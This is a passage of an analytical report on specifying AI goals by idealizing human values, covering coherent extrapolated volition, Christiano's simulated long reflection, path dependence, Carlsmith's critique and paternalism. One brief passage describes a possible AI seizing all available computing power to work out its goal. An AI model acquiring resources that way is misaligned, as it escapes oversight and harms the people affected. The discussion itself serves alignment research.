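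Bargaining could settle some of the remaining conflicts. Nick Bostrom's parliament, which Muehlhauser and Williamson adapted for one person's possible selves, can also give every person a delegate. In Bostrom's original version, delegates negotiate knowing that the alternative is to pick one of them at random and let that delegate decide everything. Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in this, which Yudkowsky acknowledged in a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023. Suppose 1% of delegates want everyone else to suffer, and that outcome is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. Even if all the other delegates would choose the best outcome for everybody, the random choice is worth

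0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to an ordinary person, which is slightly worse than nothing. The cruel 1% could therefore demand all the world's resources in exchange for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out starting from a random dictator. He added that anyone who might miss the flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg analyses the wider class of proposals in which an AI takes its goal from the whole population.

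More reflection would avoid this problem only if it made the cruel delegates kinder. Oliver Habryka is fairly optimistic about that in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026). He thinks dictators commit many of their worst acts to stay in power, and that a secure, better-informed Putin would mostly want what other people want, such as a good life for those he loves. Habryka is comparing this with an empty future or one shaped by inhuman values, and would still prefer his own values to Putin's. Commenters replied that some people enjoy terrorizing others for its own sake. A zealot's wish to see sinners in hell might also survive the loss of his belief in God, if he had come to want it for its own sake.

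Neither side has much evidence, because nobody has ever reflected under such conditions. One commenter on the reply to Habryka looked at hereditary rulers who had lived fairly free of pressure and judged about half of them pretty good. The count was informal, and those rulers had neither perfect information nor centuries to think.

People can also disagree about whom to count. Yudkowsky would start with everyone alive and let their extrapolated wants decide whether to include animals or the dead. The Arbital entry defends this as a simple boundary that most people could accept. In a comment below the entry, a reader objects that the rich might prefer weights based on present influence, and people with many children might want to count future generations. Equal weights would also sharply reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

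### Why it should not come first

Arbital advises against CEV as the goal of a first advanced AI. The AI would have to carry out an open-ended mission on its own, and even "know more" is a complicated instruction that depends on values. The programmers would probably need a system that could learn what they meant before they could tell it to pursue CEV. Arbital recommends starting with an AI that performs a limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger. The project would then try CEV, as everyone on it had agreed.

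### Combining the values people already have

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Ben Goertzel (2010) proposed a shallower target that he thought researchers could already test in simple form. The AI would collect people's goals and the beliefs those goals depend on, then look for a combined set that is consistent, compact, well supported by evidence and, on average, similar to the sets people hold.

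A small invented example shows how this works. Three villagers disagree about a dam that would stop floods downstream but drown a valley.

| | The dam would stop the floods | That would justify drowning the valley | The village should build the dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cy | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent, because anyone who accepts the first two statements should accept the third. The closest consistent sets are the villagers' own, each of which differs from the other two by a total of four answers. Good evidence that the dam would work counts against Cy's set, but Ann's and Ben's are still tied. Goertzel's method needs another setting to choose between them, such as a weight for simplicity. CEV's result would instead depend on whether Ben would still put the valley first if, for example,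 he had grown up among the families whose houses flood.

Goertzel's main objection to CEV is a variation on the Steve example. Fred wants to marry Susie and says this is because she is smart and sexy. The AI finds that she reminds him of his mother, and that if the AI reduced this unconscious attraction, he would be disgusted with himself. It concludes that he doesn't really want to marry her. Most people would be wary of an AI that told them this, although its reasoning is the same as before. The Steve example seems to appeal largely because murder is wrong, which would be a reason to stop Fred whatever he wanted on reflection.

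Goertzel also thinks that outgrowing illusions is part of being human. If Fred is wrong about Susie, he should find out for himself, and an AI that arranged his life around that discovery before he made it would take the experience from him. Goertzel also has a technical worry, which comes from using a reasoning program to repair inconsistent beliefs one at a time. The program sometimes ended up with beliefs very far from the original ones, even though a consistent set lay close to them. He admits that this process isn't quite the same as CEV.

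Goertzel concedes that his own target would keep more of humanity's bad side. Applied to the ancient Greeks, it might well have kept glorious deaths in battle. He expects the combined values to change as people do, which helps, but an AI powerful enough to act on today's values would also influence what people value next. As a mild correction, he suggests using the goals and beliefs people show in a reflective frame of mind. That would leave out desires formed in a rage without having to predict anyone's moral growth.

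According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, Goertzel renamed his "coherent aggregated volition" in 2012 because readers took "aggregated" to mean "averaged". He described the idea as a blend of different perspectives. People would do most of the blending themselves, through long discussions with those they disagree with.

Kazeev and Phan also prefer an idealized target, but they have a different objection to CEV, which is that its only test of correctness is what humanity would want. If idealized people approved of some well-meant deception, an AI following CEV would deceive. Kazeev and Phan would make honesty a fixed constraint, which would rule this out whatever people would want. They argue that almost any set of goals needs accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. They add that extrapolation already presupposes accuracy and competence, since an AI can't work out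 what people would want "if they knew more" without getting the facts right. They accept that idealized people might not insist on honesty or lawfulness. Fixing those two in advance is therefore a choice by the designers, and Yudkowsky wanted to leave such choices to humanity.

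## Simulated long reflection and the test of stability

Yudkowsky described coherent extrapolated volition in ordinary English, so a programmer would still have to decide what "thought faster" means. Christiano tried to define such a goal exactly in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would determine it. In Christiano's version, the goal is determined by a simulated person who has an immense time to think and build helpers.

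### A person, a computer and a number

The definition combines two mathematical objects. H describes a particular person's brain. The programmers collect a large amount of brain-scan data, and H is whichever model an exhaustive search would choose to explain it. T is an ideal computer with unlimited memory, which can run a program for as long as necessary. The AI's goal refers to what would happen if H interacted with T through a terminal. The outcome is definite even if nobody carries out the search or builds the computer, just as the 10^100th digit of pi is definite although nobody has calculated it.

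In the online discussion *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano says the person would probably start by making a very pleasant place to work. They would also create a community to work with, made up of copies of themselves, simulations of other people, or people found in simulated worlds like Earth. The community could then spend as long as it liked on ethics, and could simulate the real AI to see what it would do. At the end, the community outputs a number, and the real AI acts to make that number as high as possible. If the community wanted a safer AI in charge, it could choose to output a high number only if the real AI replaced itself with one.

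The real AI never has to run the simulation, because it only needs reasonable beliefs about the result. Nobody knows what the community would decide about settling distant galaxies, but it would almost certainly give a low score to a world full of torture. An AI that reasoned as well as its programmers could work that out at the start.

Simulated long reflection is attractive because the programmers don't need to solve ethics first. Christiano thought that people facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on surviving it and leave as much philosophy as they can to someone with more time. In *Indirect decision theory*, he extends this to the theory of rational choice. He is not convinced that people must work out that theory before they hand it to an AI. The reflection can also go deeper than in amplification, where many copies of a person each think briefly, because the simulated person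 can change over a very long time.

Christiano didn't think the proposal was an adequate solution and said nobody would want to run an AI with this goal. He claimed only that it was the first precisely specified goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to something terrible. Precision is useful even in a flawed proposal because it lets critics identify the step that fails.

### What the definition takes for granted

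One critic imagined replacing the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody could realistically recover the data. The definition would still pick out the same person, since it could include an exhaustive search for the data behind the code. But the AI could learn nothing about the person from the code, not even that they disapproved of torture. So a goal can be exact and still give an AI no usable guidance. Raw brain scans are a less extreme case, but an AI with modest computing power might not learn much more from them. Christiano replied that the AI could notice how well people predict one another and borrow their methods, or ask people questions. The critic wondered how anybody would answer those questions when the programmers can't define "torture".

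The AI might also do great damage before it understood its goal. If it had to simulate a large part of the reflection to find the answer, it would have a reason to seize all the computing power it could, and it wouldn't yet know that the community objected.

Another worry is that the person at the terminal, who has to build a society from nothing, could go mad or lose sight of the task. Someone with unlimited computing power might create an attractive companion, then a more attractive one, and never return to ethics. Early choices could also have large effects, since the first few people they created would help choose the next thousand. The person would also soon realize that they were hypothetical, and Christiano admitted that this would change his own views about how much hypothetical people matter. A community that came to care mainly about itself might tell the AI to serve its members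 and neglect everyone outside.

The model also has to capture whatever allows a person to grow wiser. If it only reproduced their usual opinions, a million years of simulated thought might produce only more fluent versions of them.

Christiano later moved towards a less exotic version, in which people live in the real world under the protection of their AI and can pass decisions on to slightly later people much like themselves. He explained that hypothetical people in very unfamiliar conditions might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

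### When further thought changes nothing

A simulated community has to stop thinking and give its answer. Any fixed date seems arbitrary, because another year might have changed the answer. A more natural rule is to stop when further reflection would not change it.

Write v for a person's values and R for a process of revision, such as a year spent hearing objections. R(v) stands for the values the person has afterwards. The values are reflectively stable under R if

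R(v) = v

Mathematicians call such a v a fixed point of R.

The idea resembles reflective equilibrium, a method of justification in philosophy. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman argued that people justify rules of reasoning and particular inferences by adjusting each to fit the other. They change a rule that leads to an inference they can't accept, and reject an inference that breaks a rule they won't give up. John Rawls applied this method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and gave it its name. For example, someone who believes the state should always respect property might notice that they approve of seizing a private well during a drought. They would then revise either the principle or the verdict until the two agree.

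Values can be in equilibrium in this sense without being stable. Rawls said that further examination could upset an equilibrium, so a person whose values fit together today may still revise them after a new argument. Reflective stability also requires that none of the revisions covered by R would change the person's values.

The result of the test depends heavily on R. If someone refuses to reconsider anything, R leaves every possible set of values unchanged, so whatever values they hold are stable. Reflection may also never settle. Suppose a person's weight on liberty, from 0 to 1, flips each time they think about it, so that R(v) = 1 − v. A weight of 0.5 is stable, but someone who starts at 0.2 will go to 0.8, back to 0.2, and so on forever.

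### Two stable answers from one starting point

Path dependence means that the final values depend on the order in which facts, arguments or experiences come. An invented example shows how it can survive any amount of reflection. Two identical copies of a woman are deciding how much weight to give liberty when it conflicts with security. Both start at 0.5. Argument A, that people seldom recover the liberties they surrender, moves the weight halfway to 1. Argument B, that frightened people can't make much use of liberty, moves it halfway to 0. But each copy dismisses B once her weight for liberty is above 0.7, and dismisses A once it is below 0.3. Each copy hears A and B alternately, in a new version each time.

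| Hearing | Copy that hears A first | Copy that hears B first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | A: 0.75 | B: 0.25 |
| 2 | B, dismissed: 0.75 | A, dismissed: 0.25 |
| 3 | A: 0.875 | B: 0.125 |
| 4 | B, dismissed: 0.875 | A, dismissed: 0.125 |
| 5 | A: 0.94 | B: 0.06 |

After each copy has heard each argument ten times, one copy's weight is 0.9995 and the other's is 0.0005. Both have heard the same arguments equally often, and more time only makes them surer. If R is one round of A followed by B, then 0 and 1 are both fixed points of R. An AI that simulated only one copy would find a stable answer and would not see that the opposite answer was just as available.

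There is a third fixed point. If she starts at 0.35 and hears A first, neither argument ever moves her far enough that she dismisses the other, and she settles into alternating between about 2/3 after A and 1/3 after B. Anyone who checked only at the end of each round would call her stable, although she changes her mind twice a round.

The dismissals make the two copies diverge, and they are plausible. Irving and colleagues worried about a similar habit, belief bias, in the judges of AI debates. An AI can look for this path dependence by running the reflection in several orders. If every order leads to about the same weight, the result is much better evidence of what the woman would want. If the weights differ, the AI still has no way to choose between them, because each result passes the test of stability.

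### A self the size of a galaxy

Even if every order did lead to the same place, the person might still have no idea whether to trust it. Carlsmith, in the 2021 essay that supplied the cases of Alfred and Harriet, points out that a being with full information would be nothing like a well-read human. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, "galaxy Joe", who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines running computations no human could understand. Galaxy Joe says their appeal is a little like that of happiness, and mentions abstract jazz, but thinks they probably aren't conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be an enormous mistake.

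By assumption, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process. That doesn't help him now, because he would agree whether the process had improved his values or replaced them. He also asks why only humans should have this sort of authority, when someone deciding whether to put down an old dog wouldn't ask what the dog would want if it had a galaxy-sized brain.

The difficulty can also arise from reading a novel. Carlsmith imagines one that turns most of its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too might call the change brainwashing before he reads the book, but he would call it insight afterwards.

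One possible test is whether a method of persuasion would work with any message. A speaker who could talk people into anything would fail, while a novel may work only because of what it says, and so would pass. But the test would also rule out attachment to a hometown, since most people grow attached to whatever town they grew up in, and few would call that attachment illegitimate. If a speaker persuades someone that two plus two is five, we can check the claim against an independent fact. On the view Carlsmith is examining, there is no such fact about a person's values, because the person's idealized attitudes determine what is valuable for them.

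A designer who treats idealized wants only as evidence could discount the altruist's conversion if it would leave him friendless and miserable. But the designer would then rely on a view of well-being that doesn't come from the reflection.

### Who chooses the procedure?

Carlsmith considers three ways to decide which procedure is right. One is for the designer to look for a procedure that the facts alone can justify. Full information is the best candidate, because someone who has it can learn nothing more about the world. But facts don't determine how to weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition, or whether to trust calm judgments more than heated ones.

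The designer could instead use the procedure the person favours now, but people may have conflicting views about how to reflect, just as they do about what to want. This option also gives their views about procedure more authority than their other values, so Watson's doubt about second-order desires applies again. It makes those views impossible to criticize, yet a woman who learned that her favourite method of reflection would end her devotion to her children might reasonably reject the method.

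The remaining option is to use the procedure that an idealized version of the person would choose. This is circular, since somebody has to decide how to idealize that person. A designer could break the circle by accepting any procedure that the resulting person would approve of, but as Carlsmith puts it, "Self-ratification is too cheap." A man brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing, because it led to more paperclips.

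Adding supervisors doesn't provide a natural stopping point either. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and ten more spend a thousand years checking each step, somebody can still ask why there aren't a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another group to check the checkers. Carlsmith compares this to a contest to name the largest number.

Like the gaps in an ideal adviser's knowledge, the stopping point matters much less if the result is only evidence of what is valuable. If the result defines what is valuable, stopping one step earlier or later could change what is valuable.

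### Small steps, each approving the next

Christiano replied to Carlsmith that idealized judgment is a useful guide to what is good but doesn't work as a definition. He agreed that a designer shouldn't accept just any process that approves of itself. He proposed moving in small steps instead, with each version of a person approving the next change before it happens.

A woman might trust the judgment she would have after a good night's sleep. Her rested self might trust the judgment she would have after a month of reading about the question, and that better-read self might or might not agree to an operation that tripled her memory. On a larger scale, people today could trust a future version of their society that had removed the danger of extinction and the worst conflicts, and let it choose how to reflect further. Requiring each version to approve the next rules out the paperclip case, because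 the man would have refused the brainwashing beforehand.

Approving each step doesn't rule out path dependence. Both copies of the woman weighing liberty against security took steps that seemed right to them at the time. It also doesn't guarantee that a person would approve of the overall change. Someone might agree to a hundred slight reductions in their concern for strangers, each a sensible adjustment to the one before, even though the total would have horrified them at the start.

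Christiano thinks the method quickly loses its value once people have fixed the most obvious and urgent problems, because they then have to decide which kinds of idealization are best, and eventually what is good. Even the easy steps involve value judgments. A first step can strengthen one of a person's conflicting wants over another, much as an early reform in a group can change who holds power. Carlsmith accepted the method as reasonable to defer to, including on how to continue.

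### Advisers without final authority

Carlsmith still finds idealized selves useful because he thinks many of them may agree about a great deal, even if no idealization procedure is uniquely correct. None of his remotely plausible idealized selves wants to devote his resources to eating bricks, for example, so he can call that a mistake without knowing which self is the right one.

Where they disagree, Carlsmith thinks the person has to choose. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self, however it had come about. What someone would want under certain conditions is one more fact about them, and they still have to decide what to do about it.

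Carlsmith imagines a civilization of ghosts that starts with a single copy of himself, who can travel anywhere in space and time. The copy can make more copies, invite other people to join, and try out changes to its own mind under careful supervision. Carlsmith would readily defer to the early ghosts, who understand more than he does and still resemble him. As the ghosts become harder to understand, he grows less confident in them. Eventually, whether they have gone wrong no longer seems like something he could discover, and he would have to decide for himself.

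If he is right, even a perfect simulator could only show a person where different kinds of reflection lead. The person's choice among them would not exist until they made it. OpenAI's rule about angry emails also leaves the decision to the user, but such a rule is much harder to apply when the prediction is about a future self whose reasons the user can't understand.

### Do careful thinkers end up agreeing?

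These problems would matter much less if thoughtful people reached the same conclusions regardless of the order in which they considered things. Nobody can observe a thousand years of reflection, but researchers can test whether training and a little reflection reduce the effect of order.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which cases were presented influenced professional philosophers' moral judgments as much as other academics'. They then looked for conditions that would weaken the effect. Their 2015 paper, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

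Each participant judged two cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one, somebody can flip a switch to send it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the other, somebody can stop it by pushing a hiker into its path or, in a different version, by dropping a person through a trapdoor. Half the participants saw the switch case first.

Participants also chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others how many would die. Each group also read a similar problem about a nuclear accident, with the opposite wording. The researchers told half of all participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds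 before answering.

Order and wording substantially affected the philosophers, no less than the non-philosophers. The instructions to reflect didn't reduce either effect. Philosophers who knew the problems, said they already had a stable opinion, or considered themselves experts on the issue were just as susceptible. Later studies have confirmed the findings about philosophers, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments (guest post)*.

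The earlier experiment hinted at how such effects could build up. After judging the cases, participants considered general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The order of the cases influenced whether philosophers accepted that doctrine. If a philosopher then used the doctrine to judge new cases, the order of the original cases would influence those judgments too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman call this evidence tentative, since order had no such effect on philosophers' acceptance of a principle distinguishing harmful acts from failures to help.

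The order effects in these experiments might come from carelessness or from reasoning. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* examines Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell's argument, based on three papers on order effects, that people change their moral opinions to make them consistent. On this reading, someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may notice that the switch case is similar and judge it more harshly too. More reasoning might then not remove the effect. Just as the woman choosing a flat could repair her circular preferences in three ways, someone with two conflicting moral judgments can revise either one, and the order of the cases may determine which one they revise.

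Still, 15 seconds is a very poor model of a long reflection, and a philosopher who spent a week on both cases might well discount the order in which they first appeared. The cases are also unusually hard, and *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* finds that order effects seem most noticeable when a judgment is difficult. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, another study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, cautions that judgments about honesty, fairness or one's own family may behave differently. The experiments show that expertise and brief reflection are not enough to remove path dependence, but they can't show how much would remain after centuries of reflection.

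There are only arguments about whether the values of whole societies would converge. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research organization Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask whether future people will deliberately bring about a mostly great future. They had argued earlier that such a future is a narrow target, so a rough agreement to be kind and prosperous might miss it. They doubt that most people will converge on the right moral view and act on it, which would be one way to hit the target. If moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, the right view may be too alien to motivate people even when they recognize it. If it does depend on people's attitudes, those who start with different values have little reason to arrive at the same very specific ones.

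Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that a more likely route is partial agreement followed by trade. A minority who care deeply about doing what is best could bargain with people who mostly want other things. This works only under the right conditions, because a group can also extract concessions by threatening to cause suffering, as in Cederborg's case of the cruel 1%. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that people would have to try very hard to find out what is best, even when the answer at first seems strange.

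Their question is about agreement among many people, and one person's reflection could be stable even if everyone else's led elsewhere. But their doubt also applies to an argument that might persuade an individual to defer to a long reflection. If all good procedures converge, the argument goes, a person who ignores them misses the right answer, and if they don't converge, no answer is better than another and nothing is lost by deferring. This is a reasonable bet for someone who has little idea what they value. But a woman who is already sure she wants to protect her children, and would still want to after any reflection she now trusts, has something to lose. If the procedures diverge, she might give up her children's safety for a result that a different order of arguments would have reversed.

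## The proposed stopping points compared

Few people would let the outcome of a simulated reflection determine their children's safety, and most of the cases include a proposal for stopping sooner. The table lists these proposals in rough order of how much idealization they allow. This report has so far only briefly mentioned the first two, which are correcting only the means people choose and stopping at what they would readily agree to.

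| Stopping point | Reason offered | Main difficulty | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mistaken means and leave intrinsic wants alone | The person's own ends stay in charge | People have no clear list of their ends | The petrol mistaken for gin |
| Stop where the person would readily agree | Helpers predict badly and like to interfere | Agreement depends on who explains, and to whom | Fred and the two boxes |
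| Disclose what would matter, then accept the decision | Patients who know the facts can speak for themselves | They may hear the facts without understanding them | Informed consent |
| Count only choices the person never contradicts | Nobody has to guess which choice was the mistake | Few comparisons may survive | Circular choices |
| Raise political knowledge to the maximum and change nothing else | Uninformed votes may not serve voters' own aims | Voters can't check the estimate | The informed public |
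| Trust calm choices | Strong feelings narrow attention | Calm people underrate pain and craving | Pain relief in labour |
| Enforce limits people set for themselves | They foresaw the temptation | They didn't foresee everything | Late-night videos |
| Predict regret, but let the user decide | A prediction isn't a decision | The user may be unavailable | Published rules for AI assistants |
| Judge advice after its consequences | Some bad advice looks good at first | Living with a choice can change the judge | Training on hindsight |
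| Give an accurate picture of each option | A want based on a false picture isn't for the real option | Pictures persuade as well as inform | The ideal adviser |
| Act only where extrapolated wants agree | People stay free where they differ | A majority could agree to exclude the rest | Coherent extrapolated volition |
| Reflect until values stop changing | More thought would make no difference | Opposite values can both be stable | Simulated long reflection |

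### Correcting only means

In *Desires, Whims and Values* (2003), Hubin uses an example to distinguish derivative desires from basic ones. Gil wants the attention of Gwendolyn, who likes muscular men, so he wants to buy a body-building course he sees advertised in a comic book. The course doesn't work. His desire for it derives from his desire for Gwendolyn's attention and a false belief about how to get it. A good adviser would correct the belief and leave the basic desire alone. On Hubin's view, a basic desire may be immoral or imprudent, but it can't be irrational in itself.

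The means-only rule also covers people who describe their ends badly. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a grieving father uses a magic charm to wish his dead son back to life, and apparently the son's mangled, decaying body comes to the door. The charm grants the wish as worded, but the father gets nothing he wanted. Hubin can explain this because he bases advice on people's actual desires, which they can misdescribe or even be wrong about.

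Hubin stops at means because of cases like that of a woman who loves the taste of tripe. If she vividly pictured where it comes from, she would never want to eat it again, purely out of squeamishness, though merely knowing the source might not affect her. Hubin thinks her present desire still gives her a reason to eat tripe. He calls desires that an idealization wrongly destroys "truants" and those it wrongly creates "counterfeits". Correcting only means is a principled stopping point because it avoids having to tell counterfeits from real improvements, which anyone who goes further must do.

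The means-only rule would be easy to apply to a machine whose ends are written down. Carlsmith imagines a robot whose programmers have typed "maximize paperclips" into a slot reserved for its goal. They could make the robot far better informed and check that the slot hadn't changed. People have no such slot, and only one of Carlsmith's eight cases, that of Alfred and his robot puppy, clearly fits the rule. In most of the others, someone first has to decide which of a person's conflicting attitudes is the end. Carlsmith suspects that idealization appeals to people partly because they mistake it for this simpler, means-only correction.

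This can go wrong when, for example, Betty supports a cause because she wants to impress Beatrice. If the cause is only a means to Beatrice's approval, a helper who learns that Beatrice has lost interest should advise Betty to drop it too. Betty might find that advice insulting. She may have started out wanting approval but now care about the cause for its own sake, or she may want both and never have had to choose.

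Cass Sunstein's *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism* (2013) compares correcting people's means to using a GPS, which suggests a route to wherever the driver wants to go. He then imagines a GPS that forces the car to take the best route. The driver would reach the right place, but some drivers enjoy the scenery or feel nostalgic about a longer road, so arriving quickly is not their only end. Sunstein accepts that the line between means and ends is not always sharp. The example also shows that a helper can leave a person's ends alone and still be very coercive.

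Hubin thinks some basic desires shouldn't count. An unwilling addict's craving may be basic, but the addict regards it as alien. Hubin therefore proposes that a desire gives a person a reason only if it doesn't conflict with their values. Harmless whims still count, such as his wish to roll up his suit trousers and stomp through puddles. But a helper then has to tell values from other desires, as well as ends from means. Hubin leaves open what makes something a value, and what to do when one value supports a desire and another rules it out.

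### Stopping at ready agreement

Yudkowsky's limit for people helping their friends is to go only as far as the friend would readily agree, which avoids sorting wants into means and ends. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He mentions parents and children as an exception, but a dangerous one. Someone helping Betty could ask whether Beatrice has anything to do with her enthusiasm. If Betty readily admits it, she may decide to drop the cause. If she says she would support it anyway, the helper should stop.

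The limit is harder to apply to someone who refuses to hear an argument than to someone who hears it and rejects it. In one version of the diamond story, Fred refuses to consider box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition here muddled.

Fred should get box A if ready agreement means what he would actually say when someone told him, and box B if it means what he would say after listening properly. On the second reading, though, the helper would be serving a more open-minded man than Fred. The first reading is safer, because a helper who disagrees with someone can always decide that they weren't really listening. It can also be kinder than it sounds, since the helper could give Fred box A and keep box B safe until he has looked inside box A.

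Other people agree too easily. Suppose a colleague tells a woman to leave her job because it bores her, and she readily agrees. That evening her brother tells her to stay because the pay is good, and she agrees just as readily. A helper who relied on her agreement could justify either choice. Her agreement is good evidence of what she wants only if she wouldn't have agreed as readily to the opposite, so the helper should present both cases to her in both orders, as with the AI debates about the job abroad.

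A sufficiently persuasive AI could make many people behave like her. The better it explains things, the more wants people will readily agree to, including some that a less skilful helper could never have talked them into. Yudkowsky's reasons for the limit don't address this. A designer could count agreement only when it follows from a plain statement that the person can check, such as "The diamond is in the other box", and not when it follows from a moving speech about what diamonds mean.

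A helper can't solve the problem by acting first and waiting for approval either. *Anti-Anti-Anti-Paternalism* (2007) cites research finding that people who choose present benefits over future ones regret it at first, but after enough time, the people with regrets are those who chose the future benefits. If an assistant talked a man out of a family holiday to protect his savings, he might be grateful at first and regret it ten years later.

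### How the other limits differ

Sobel's reply to Enoch is based on accurate acquaintance with the options, which goes further than either of these limits because it allows information to change what a person wants for its own sake. The law's materiality standard is more cautious because it requires a doctor to predict only what would matter to the patient, not what the patient will decide.

Limits that people set for themselves are unusual among the stopping points because they can justify refusing a person's current request. Reflective stability doesn't depend on how close the resulting values are to the person's present ones. Someone's values might become stable after an afternoon's thought, or only after changing into something the person would now find incomprehensible.

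### Does the first correction lead to the last?

Someone might argue that there is no consistent place to stop. If a friend should bring lemonade because the person would ask for it with a little more knowledge, then surely an AI should do what the person would want if they knew everything and had thought about it for a million years.

A person can accept the correction for Gil and consistently reject all the others, because the later steps need reasons that the first one didn't. Gil's own desire for attention is enough to justify telling him that the course is useless. Repairing circular preferences among three flats requires a further view about which comparison to give up. Leaving Fred's wish to kill Steve out of his volition means giving authority to his hope of becoming less hateful. A long reflection requires him to trust versions of himself whose reasons he may not understand.

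Rizzo and Whitman make a more careful version of the argument about what people will probably do in *Little Brother Is Watching You* (2009). They criticize "new paternalists", who want governments to help people achieve their own goals. New paternalists look for people's true well-being partly in the choices those people would make with perfect information and sober reflection. Rizzo and Whitman argue that accepting one new paternalist policy makes more restrictive policies more likely, though not inevitable.

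Small differences make this kind of slide easier. A butter knife is similar to a steak knife, a steak knife to a dagger, and a dagger to a sword. Rizzo and Whitman accept that people can sometimes hold an arbitrary line, but think it is harder to defend than a sharp natural one. The legal age of adulthood is arbitrary, since people just below it may be almost indistinguishable from people just above it. They also point out that the people who draw a line may not decide on the next proposal. The same could happen at an AI company, where one team might set a limit on idealization and another might train the next model.

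In Cato Unbound's *The Rise of the New Paternalism* (2010), Glen Whitman lists increasingly intrusive policies, from default rules through cooling-off periods for expensive purchases and taxes on fatty foods to bans on ingredients such as trans fats. Richard Thaler, whose proposals with Sunstein Whitman had criticized among others, answered in Cato Unbound (2010) with a mock diagnosis of "nudgephobia", the fear of being gently nudged down a slope while standing on flat ground.

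Thaler is right that helping someone once doesn't by itself create a slippery slope, but his joke assumes there is no slope already, which Whitman denies. The steps on Whitman's list differ mainly in how much force they use. A warning label and a ban might both depend on the same modest guess that shoppers would avoid trans fats if they understood the risk. A government could move from labels to bans without idealizing anyone more deeply, so a limit on idealization alone wouldn't stop it.

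The argument is more worrying when applied to vividness. Sunstein distinguishes factual warnings, which aim to change what people believe, from graphic ones, which may change what they prefer without changing their beliefs, though he adds that graphic warnings can also affect beliefs by making a risk seem more serious. An anti-smoking campaign might begin with the number of deaths, then show a diseased lung, then a film of a patient struggling to breathe, and finally the same film with sad music and the patient's small daughter. Each version differs only a little from the one before, and the campaigners can give the same reason for each, that smokers don't fully appreciate what the disease is like. So the reply that different steps need different reasons doesn't help here.

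Denny and the woman who loves tripe both already know the relevant facts, and both would change their minds if they pictured those facts more vividly. Many people would still say that Denny had seen something important about the lives he could save, while the woman had merely felt sick. They probably say this because they think saving lives matters and squeamishness doesn't. That may well be right, but it is a judgment about what is worth wanting, and it doesn't follow from the idea of picturing the facts accurately.

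A helper can reduce the danger by showing Denny both sides. He could watch a film about a family affected by malaria, then spend an evening playing the piano he is thinking of buying. He could also decline the film. Neither precaution would show exactly where information becomes persuasion, but Denny would at least know that someone was trying to influence him and would have seen what he might be giving up.

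### Stakes, reversibility and the chance to ask

Deciding how far to idealize a want doesn't settle how to act on the result. Yudkowsky lists several ways to help Fred once someone knows where the diamond is. They could advise him to ask for box B, let him look inside the boxes, or just hand him box B. They could destroy box A with a flamethrower, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let Fred make his mistake and learn from it. The idealization is equally shallow in every case, but Fred has a real decision to make only if he is advised or looks inside the boxes.

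When a helper can ask the person what they want, a shallow prediction is usually enough, because it only has to identify what to ask about. When the helper can't ask, it may have to rely on a deeper prediction, since there is no better evidence. The person can't object in that case either, so the helper should prefer an action that the person can undo later, even if another action fits the prediction slightly better.

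Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to have his loft cleared while he is in hospital. He believes there is only junk up there. While he is under anaesthetic, an hour before the van is due, the assistant learns from an old inventory that one box holds letters from his late wife. The assistant should keep that box and let the van take the rest. It doesn't have to work out how he feels about the letters, because he can still throw them away next week. Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to behave similarly when human wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory to extrapolate. It could leave the problem pending and call a programmer instead of guessing.

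If the man had known about the letters and asked the assistant to get rid of them, there would be no false belief to correct. The assistant might still suspect that he was acting out of grief and would regret it within a year. Since the letters are irreplaceable and a box takes up little room, the assistant could reasonably keep them until he came home and ask him once more. If he gave the same answer, it should discard them.

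High stakes can favour either overruling a person or deferring to them. Yudkowsky imagines giving Fred a genie that explains why a wish is dangerous but grants it when Fred angrily orders it to stop arguing. He sees little moral difference between killing Fred by giving him this genie and shooting him. But a doctor must accept a patient's refusal of a life-saving operation if the patient understands the risk.

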